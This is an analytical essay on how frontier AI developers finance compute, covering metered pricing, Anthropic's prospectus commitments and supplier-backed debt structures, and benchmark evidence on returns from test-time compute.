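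However, he expects the whole industry's capital spending to be about $2 trillion in 2027 and the leading developers to take in hundreds of billions. The developers can't yet pay for the data centres they use, so other companies and lenders have to. The price of compute also rises as developers outbid everyone else for it. Patel said that SpaceX had sold capacity for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. A developer that pays $40 million per megawatt and earns $50 million has $10 million left for training, compared with $40 million if it paid $10 million.

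### How metered pricing ties income to test-time compute

Whether a developer earns more when its models think for longer depends on how it charges. OpenAI sells subscriptions to consumers, and Friar says the company added usage-based pricing for workplaces and for programmers who build on its models. Anthropic's business customers also mostly pay by the token.

With a price of p per token, a model that answers Q queries of n tokens each earns Q·n·(p − c) after serving costs. Dividing by the development cost gives the return:

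r = Q·n·(p − c)/F

The model that cost $2 billion to develop serves 100 billion queries of 1,000 tokens, at a serving cost of $10 per million tokens. If the developer charges $30 per million, each query brings in 3 cents and costs 1 cent to serve. The remaining 2 cents per query add up to $2 billion over the model's life, which exactly repays the development cost, so r is 1. If each query used ten times the tokens and customers still bought all 100 billion, the model would earn $20 billion after serving costs. Then r would be 10, enough to pay for a successor that costs ten times as much. Even if the higher price per query eliminated four out of five queries, r would still be 2.

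The revenue from extra tokens is the strongest reason to think that test-time compute loosens the financial limit on scaling. Ord counts these tokens as a cost that customers must be persuaded to pay, while a developer that charges a markup on every token counts them as extra profit. The arithmetic is the same, and the disagreement is over how many customers will pay 30 cents for an answer that used to cost 3 cents.

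The link between usage and revenue is much weaker without metered pricing. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee pays the same however long the model reasons, so each extra token reduces the developer's margin. Estrada (2026), in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*, reports Friar's statement that OpenAI's most advanced users consume seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user. Under metered pricing, such a customer pays seven times as much, but on a flat fee they only cost more to serve. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that 95% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and OpenAI plans to show them advertisements. An advertiser has no obvious reason to pay more because an answer took longer to compute.

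Friar also expects some customers to pay for results, for example by giving the developer a share of a new drug's value. The developer would then pay for every token itself, and would gain from extra test-time compute only when it made success more likely.

Metered prices can fall, too. The Paypers reports that OpenAI has cut the price of its cheaper models and told investors that usage went up. In the example, a cut from $30 to $20 per million tokens would halve the profit on each token, so customers would have to use twice as many tokens to keep r unchanged.

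### If revenue grows more slowly than spending

An obvious objection is that the loop works only while revenue keeps up with spending, and developers commit to the spending first. In April 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing sources, that Friar had told other executives OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough, according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. OpenAI had also missed several monthly revenue targets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, short of the billion it had wanted by the end of 2025, while planning to spend as much as $600 billion on compute by 2030.

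Friar and Altman called the report "ridiculous" and said they agreed on buying as much compute as they could. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Hits Core Targets Despite Stretch Goals*, Friar later said that every company she had worked for set internal "stretch goals" and that demand was still growing. Her fuller answer is in the January post, where she concedes that growth is uneven and that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance. She says OpenAI manages this by renting from partners instead of owning, writing flexibility into its contracts, and committing money in stages as demand appears. The strength of this answer depends on how many of the contracts OpenAI could shrink or leave, and the post gives no figures.

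Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI later raised its compute plan by more than 40% in a July presentation to investors, while lowering its expected cash burn to $278 billion. This fits the view that revenue pays for compute, since OpenAI apparently expects revenue to rise by more than its costs. But to burn $278 billion, it must also expect to raise a great deal of outside money.

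Amodei's answer is to buy less compute than the most hopeful forecast would justify. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. Amodei said that if revenue were $800 billion instead, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. At fivefold growth, revenue would be only $250 billion. He therefore plans for hundreds of billions, and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn customers away if demand is higher.

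Amodei also sees the margin on serving as a cushion against weak demand. In his example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. It makes $50 billion before other costs. If demand falls short, the company uses the spare computers for research and its profit shrinks, but it breaks even on compute as long as customers use a third of the total. Below that it loses money, though it has more compute for building its next model. Amodei concludes that a company in this industry makes a profit mostly because it underestimated demand, and a loss mostly because it overestimated demand.

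He said in the same interview that Anthropic might turn a profit in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, and in the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third, revenue rose another 47% to $16.96 billion, but Anthropic lost $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its operating costs had grown faster than revenue, by about 65%.

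The Tech Portal also reported that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months under signed contracts, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate, so revenue will have to keep growing quickly to cover those payments along with salaries and other expenses. Anthropic can also draw on the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September and the $81.3 billion it raised by selling shares in November.

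## The view that the upfront bill has moved to data-centre capacity

Anthropic signed the contracts behind those payments before it knew how many customers it would have. One view of AI finance, based on this fact, is that the large early bill has moved from the training run to the data centre.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes a mismatch in the company's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has committed to pay for computing years ahead, while much of its revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments were about $265.6 billion, up from $55 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's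 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). For every dollar Anthropic had promised its suppliers, customers had promised Anthropic about 4 cents. Counting leased equipment would widen the gap.

Fast growth makes the problem much worse. If a developer's compute triples every year and it has to order 18 months ahead, it must order 3^1.5, or about 5.2, times the capacity it runs today. With a 12-month lead, it must order three times today's capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, so its revenue could have paid for about twice the compute it was using, with nothing left for staff. If compute grew by only 10% a year, an 18-month lead would mean ordering 1.15 times today's capacity, which current revenue would cover. The need for outside money therefore comes mainly from the speed of scaling, and it would arise whether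 the new chips were for training or for answering queries.

### From an order to the first customer

Anthropic's largest contract is for TPUs, the specialised AI chips that Broadcom produces for Google. It has agreed to lease them for five years at a total rent of about $161.2 billion before interest, and neither side can cancel unless there is a default. As soon as it signs, before it has any chips, Anthropic carries the risk that customers won't want the capacity.

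In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged $63 billion to buy chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). The money goes to a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to borrow, buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. About $43.5 billion, or 69%, is senior debt, which the vehicle has to repay first if money runs short. The rest is junior debt, and Blackstone is providing the part of it that has been firmly committed.

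Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The lenders therefore wanted more than Anthropic's promise to pay rent, so Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

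Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle still owes $100, of which $69 is senior debt, and the chips sell for $40. Broadcom adds $32.50, bringing the total to $72.50. The senior lenders get their $69 back, and the junior lenders get $3.50 of their $31. Broadcom and the junior lenders share the loss, and the senior lenders are at risk only if Broadcom can't pay. Broadcom could owe about $43 billion on this deal and up to $29 billion on an earlier one. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, has warned that the risk would rise if Broadcom did several such deals in quick succession.

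The chips also need a building with power. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* identifies one such site from the filings of TeraWulf, a data-centre company. TeraWulf will lease Anthropic about 401 megawatts of capacity in Hawesville, Kentucky, and expects to deliver it between late 2027 and early 2028. The site's owner bears the cost and risk of construction, but Anthropic would also lose sales if the site were delayed. The lease runs for 20 years. If each set of chips is used for five years, Anthropic will have to fill the building about four times, and it does not yet have customers for the later sets.

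Anthropic's payments start when the capacity arrives, and it owes them whether or not it has customers for that capacity. It can pay up to $42 billion of the rent without customers' money by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom, which are loans that Broadcom can turn into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so it would get $100 worth of shares for every $85 it was owed. The credit therefore becomes more expensive when Anthropic would need it most, and existing shareholders bear part of the cost.

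A cloud company can take the place of the vehicle. Amazon buys the chips and builds the data centres with its own money, including a campus dedicated to Anthropic's models. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Mint's *Explained* describes the true-up clause that enforces this. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of computing, it would still owe Amazon the other $30 billion. Amazon pays upfront and depends on Anthropic staying solvent, while Anthropic bears the risk of weak demand for a decade.

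### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By the final version of its prospectus in November 2026, Anthropic had committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reported that a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September put the spending at $518 billion or more. The figures don't all count the same things, but part of the increase came from new commitments. The minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in the public filing in October.

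This is how Tom's Hardware set out the main contracts in the October filing:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases, more capacity from 2027 | No, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
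| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only on a breach or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | Only on a breach or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | $34.9 billion can lapse if Lambda has no site in time |
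| AMD | over $20 billion expected | from 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | $125–150 billion estimated | delivery 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on the capacity supplied |

According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), about half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, at an average of roughly $106 billion a year, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic would need more than $200 billion a year to keep earning about $2 for every dollar of compute, so Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) is right that the plan requires annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Mint also reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of planned capacity for which Anthropic has not fixed a dollar amount.

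### The cost of a wrong forecast

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company links the rise to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which means its compute spending in a given quarter barely changes when demand rises. It would have placed its main orders for the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025, when it was a far smaller company. Its revenue was only $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, and ten times that in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

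The $2.08 therefore overstates Anthropic's efficiency, because it reflects a forecast that was too low as well as real efficiency gains. The benefit of the low forecast ends when bigger orders arrive. In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose by about $5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. If the costs rose from $5.6 billion to about $10.6 billion, revenue per compute dollar fell to roughly $1.60. Anthropic had already warned investors that margins could shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

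Underestimating demand also has a cost. Anthropic says customers have wanted more than its computers could supply, and that compute bought at short notice usually costs more per unit. The SpaceXAI deal looks like a short-notice purchase. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity that began arriving that same month. By October, it had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

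Whether it is worse to order too much capacity or too little depends on how long the mistake lasts. Dylan Patel's prices suggest that a megawatt costs about $12 million a year under a long contract and perhaps $30 million a year when bought in a hurry. A developer that is a megawatt short therefore pays an extra $18 million a year until its next order arrives, or $18 million to $27 million in all. An unneeded megawatt wastes $12 million a year, so ordering too much is cheaper if demand catches up within about 18 months. If demand never catches up, the developer pays $60 million over a five-year lease for capacity it didn't need. These prices give developers good reason to order generously while they expect growth to continue, but they would also make a lasting slowdown very expensive.

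### Where the early money comes from

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering raised $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, and the company received $91.6 billion of that. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of these buyers make chips or rent out computing, so some of that money is likely to return to them as orders.

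The two sales brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before fees. At the end of September it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit. The total, about $264 billion, would cover nearly 60% of the commitments due by the end of 2030. Customers or new investors would have to supply the other $186 billion or so, plus the money for salaries and all other expenses.

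However, the company has spent little of its investors' money so far. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, thezvi notes. This is the best evidence against the view that outside capital pays for usage. Most of that capital has so far worked more like a guarantee, since few suppliers would sign ten-year contracts with a company that had no reserves. The company still needs that guarantee, and only investors could provide one this large so quickly.

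Suppliers have also offered Anthropic credit. Besides Broadcom's $42 billion, Google has offered up to $20 billion and Amazon up to $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Amazon releases its money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity.

Suppliers such as chipmakers and cloud companies also need outside money, and have raised hundreds of billions of dollars for their spending plans, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Much of what they have committed doesn't appear on their balance sheets as debt. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of such commitments in the second quarter of 2026, EconoTimes reports, and said these can have the same economic effects as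 debt.

Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street* describes how Meta kept one data centre off its books. In October 2025 Meta issued a $30 billion bond, which roughly doubled its debt. It financed its Hyperion site in Louisiana separately, through a joint venture with the fund manager Blue Owl, which put in about $3 billion for an 80% stake. The venture then borrowed $27 billion, and Meta pays it rent. Meta can leave every four years, so its accounts don't show the lease as a long-term liability. But if Meta leaves and a sale doesn't raise enough to repay the bondholders and Blue Owl, Meta has to cover the shortfall. The venture's bonds pay 6.58%, against 5.5% on Meta's comparable bonds. That adds about $290 million a year in interest on the $27 billion, though Meta still bears most of the risk.

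Anthropic is exposed to this borrowing even where it isn't the borrower. It warned in the prospectus that some of its partners rely on outside finance and credit support. If that funding or support becomes unavailable or more expensive, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Anthropic could then run short of computers however many customers it had.

The companies are also tied to one another. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing and resell its models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites the International Monetary Fund's worry about a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, in which share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and cloud companies would lose revenue that customers had promised, all at once. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, similarly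 says that supplier guarantees can protect each lender while concentrating risk in the financial system as a whole.

### How much can Anthropic cancel or redirect?

The headline total overstates what Anthropic must pay if things go badly. Its agreement with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but the initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards. Cancelling would save around $37 billion a year, a large amount for a company of its size. The estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 also depends on conditions. The Indian Express concludes that Anthropic could end up spending less than the published totals.

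Most of the other commitments are firm. The SpaceXAI contract is about 15% of the roughly $800 billion in the October filing, and Reuters found that about 80% of the spending in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. SpaceX can also cancel its contract. It trains its own models on the same computers and could take them back when Anthropic has the most customers. Under contracts such as Nscale's, Anthropic pays only for capacity it has received and accepted. That protects Anthropic if the supplier is late, but not if the computers arrive on time and there are too few customers to use them.

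Another reply is that the computers won't stand idle. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, with software that spreads work across four families of chips, so if customers use less, it can give the spare capacity to research, much as Amodei suggested. But this doesn't replace the lost revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute, at most 27% of which served paying customers. If demand had fallen by half, research would have gained less than a fifth more compute, while revenue would have dropped to about $8.1 billion, less than the cost of the compute.

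Anthropic could also try to rent spare capacity to others, as SpaceX already does, if its contracts allow it. The price would depend on whether other developers still wanted more compute, and they might not if the whole market had slowed. TPUs, the largest item on Anthropic's list, could be especially hard to rent out. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that they carry more re-leasing risk than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them.

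## What extra test-time compute buys

Anthropic's customers will use all the computing capacity it has ordered only if heavier use gives them better results. On benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, extra test-time compute barely raises scores on some medical questions but more than triples them on some programming tasks.

### Two shapes of return

A reasoning model's score tends to rise by the same amount each time it uses ten times as many tokens to think. Ord found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025. On MATH level 5, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions, using 30 times as many tokens raised the score by 28 percentage points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. If an answer initially costs 1 cent, the first 19-point gain adds 9 cents to the cost and the next would add 90.

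Repeated attempts follow a different curve. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. They found that coverage c after k attempts often fits

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved follows a power law, which means it shrinks by the same factor each time the attempts increase tenfold. On a sample of MATH problems, a small Llama model from Meta left 17.1% unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.6% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase therefore cut the unsolved share by a factor of about 3.3.

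The curve rises this slowly because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving each problem in the easy half per attempt, and a one in a thousand chance for each problem in the hard half. Ten attempts at each problem would solve about 33% of them, 100 attempts 55% and 1,000 attempts 82%. After the first hundred attempts, nearly all the gains come from the hard half.

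Repeated attempts by a cheap model can still be better value than one attempt by an expensive model. Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a cheap open-weight model, on 300 real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts per bug fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per bug by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

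### Why some methods level off

Coverage counts a problem as solved if the right answer is anywhere among the attempts, but a customer wants one answer. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, identifies this as a recurring problem in studies of test-time compute. Some studies also give the system information it would not have in actual use, such as the answer key, or leave out costs such as that of training the program that picks the answer.

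The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be very large. On the MATH problems, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

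The accuracy of majority voting levels off because extra attempts only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among a few attempts will sometimes produce the right answer, but a vote among 10,000 will almost always produce the wrong one.

Better ways of choosing among a model's solutions help. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) tests a method that tries to refute the individual claims in each solution. In several experiments, majority voting levelled off or fluctuated as the number of solutions grew, while the claim-checking method improved more steadily. It helped less where the majority answer was already reliable. With code and formal proofs, a computer can test every attempt, so performance rises with coverage, the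 share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

The gains from longer reasoning also level off. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped benchmark results by the half-year of each model's release. In every period, scores flattened as models used more tokens, though newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and could usually use more before they stopped improving. A test's maximum score can't fully explain this, because *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also points to sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, which has no maximum.

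### Longer reasoning or better training

A reasoning model's extra training is a one-time cost, but the tokens in its longer answers cost money every time it is used, so it matters how much of the model's improvement comes from each.

In October 2025, Ord estimated how much of Sonnet 3.7's gain over the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from training and how much from test-time compute, assuming that Anthropic had trained the newer model from the older one. Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores at several reasoning lengths against token count on a logarithmic scale and drew a line through the points. Extending the line back to the older model's token count gives the score Sonnet 3.7 would get with equally short answers. Ord credits training with the gap between that score and the older model's, and test-time compute with the rest of the gain.

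| Test | Gain from training, at equal token use | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's analysis covers one model from one company, and the two Claude models may differ in ways other than reinforcement learning. Ord argues that any such difference would make the true gain from reinforcement learning even smaller. A straight line also can't continue past a score of 100%, so Ord tried S-shaped curves on the mock AIME, where this matters most. Training's share was still much smaller.

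The 82% is the share of the improvement that someone has to pay for again with every answer, not the share that would remain without reinforcement learning. That training taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, and without it most of the 28 points on MATH would probably disappear.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had estimated a roughly even split that August. They estimated how a model family's scores rise with pre-training compute, then worked out how much more of it the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much to match o1. Their central estimate across models and tests was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100.

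Sonnet 3.7 can run with its extended reasoning switched off, so Ho and Berg could compare the gain with and without it. An even split of a tenfold gain means that training and extended reasoning each multiplied effective compute by about 3.2.

However, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended reasoning off. Ho and Berg noted this but counted the resulting gain as training. At Ord's rate for MATH level 5, the extra tokens are worth about 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training would raise training's share of the 34-point gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%, much closer to the half that Ho and Berg attribute to it. Ord's division is the better guide to running costs, because customers pay for the extra tokens whether extended reasoning is on or off.

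Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few data points, had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and ignored other improvements in training methods. They found that about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no gain from reasoning. The gains were large in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken.

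### Newer models at much larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, run mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute. It covered six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made ten separate attempts at every task in five benchmarks.

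A run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting both input and output. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and was told whether each was right in only half the runs. A run ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at the largest budget McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

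| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
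| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench looks small because the largest budget was only 1.4 times the usual one, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On HealthBench, all six stopped improving within the usual budget. Results on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the average is based on only 12 problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training.

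McFadyen and colleagues also used the Institute's earlier data on hacking. The Institute had given ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 exercises in breaking into computer systems, and all ten were still improving at the limit. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

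McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps most when the model can use it to search, test and revise. That would explain the strong gains in mathematics and hacking, but the weak result on HealthBench may also come from how they ran or graded it.

They split the improvement between generations of models into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, including the hacking exercises, and were more reliable on all but HealthBench. They needed fewer tokens on four, but showed no significant saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

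So newer models mostly solved more tasks, and only sometimes solved the same tasks more cheaply. A developer that releases a better model can therefore expect customers to spend compute on tasks that earlier models couldn't solve, but can't count on savings to pay for it.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by anywhere from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Emadi's warning applies to these gains because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each one was right, and 9 when it didn't. A customer with a hard question usually has no answer key, so the 9-point gain is closer to what they would see, though it may still be too high. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell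 on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had found one.

They also calculated the effect of splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts instead of using it all on one long attempt. Again counting a task as solved if any attempt was correct, this added 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On a long task, all ten short attempts may run out of tokens before making much progress. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with the budget split.

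All these runs used one simple set-up, so a developer that tailored its tools to each task might get more from the same tokens.

### Trading training compute for test-time compute

A developer can sometimes reach the same score with a model trained on less compute by letting it compute for longer on each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated this tradeoff for models of GPT-4's generation. On most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. On tasks where a computer can check answers with little computation, they expected that 100,000 to a million times as much compute per answer could replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

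Those estimates predate reasoning models, but Ruiloba Portilla's figures from newer ones are similar. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models trained with ten times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of the trade-off is larger, at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold. Because the comparison is between different models, it also reflects other differences in how developers built them.

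At either rate, the swap suits a model with few users. The example model costs $2 billion to develop and 1 cent per query to serve. If the developer spent a tenth as much on development and used 25 times the tokens per query, it would save $1.8 billion once but pay another 24 cents per query, so it would be worse off after 7.5 billion queries. If the less heavily trained model were also smaller, and each token cost a third as much, the developer would be worse off after about 25 billion. Both figures are well below the 100 billion queries that the example model serves.

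Test-time compute can also replace training compute only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more per token on an easier benchmark.

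Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, consider the case where test-time compute multiplies training compute, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. Both would then face the same diminishing returns. In the scaling law they use, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining reducible part of a model's prediction error by about 30%. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could change this, because models would no longer learn only from human text.

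Heavy test-time use also changes which model a developer should train. A common rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to use about 20 training tokens per weight, which gives the lowest prediction error for a given training budget. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the rule to include repeated attempts. Their calculation uses two budgets:

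training compute = 6 × weights × training tokens

test-time compute per token = 2 × weights × attempts

A model with a tenth of the weights can train on ten times as many tokens and make ten times as many attempts with the same training and inference compute. Its smaller size reduces its accuracy per attempt, and the scaling law estimates when the extra training text and attempts make up for that.

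Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 small models, and it favoured much smaller models trained on much more text. They compared models with equal budgets on predicting the last word of a passage. The best model that followed the usual rule had 455 million weights, about 9 billion training tokens and two attempts, and scored 27.3%. A model with 37 million weights, about 115 billion training tokens and 27 attempts scored 49.9%. The smaller model scored higher on all eight tests.

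The largest of these models had 901 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have, and some of the scores were close to zero. A problem also counted as solved if any attempt was correct, so the advantage would shrink wherever the developer has to pick one answer. After further training on specific tasks, the law's optimal amount of extra text per weight was somewhat lower, but the smaller, longer-trained models still did better.

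Commercial developers have been moving toward more training tokens per weight anyway. Google trained Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, on 8 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per weight. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the Chinchilla rule halves about every 15 months. The financial benefit to a developer is a lower cost per answer. Roberts and colleagues hold the training budget fixed, so their result gives no reason to expect lower upfront costs.

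### The most expensive attempts

Developers often set records by spending far more per task than customers normally would. *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes from price data that much of the progress on hard benchmarks has required more expensive models, even though the price of reaching any given score has fallen quickly.

OpenAI's o3 is an early example. In December 2024 the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, reported that a preview version scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase. They later estimated that the cheaper setting cost $200 per puzzle, which would put the more expensive one at around $34,000.

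By 2026, developers were spending heavily on unsolved problems. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found better ones. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that AI systems can explore difficult approaches for longer than mathematicians can.

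After mathematicians checked the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. It published the curve but not the cost in dollars. OpenAI chose the problem for this measurement because a model had already solved it, so the curve can't show how often the same amount of compute would solve other open problems.

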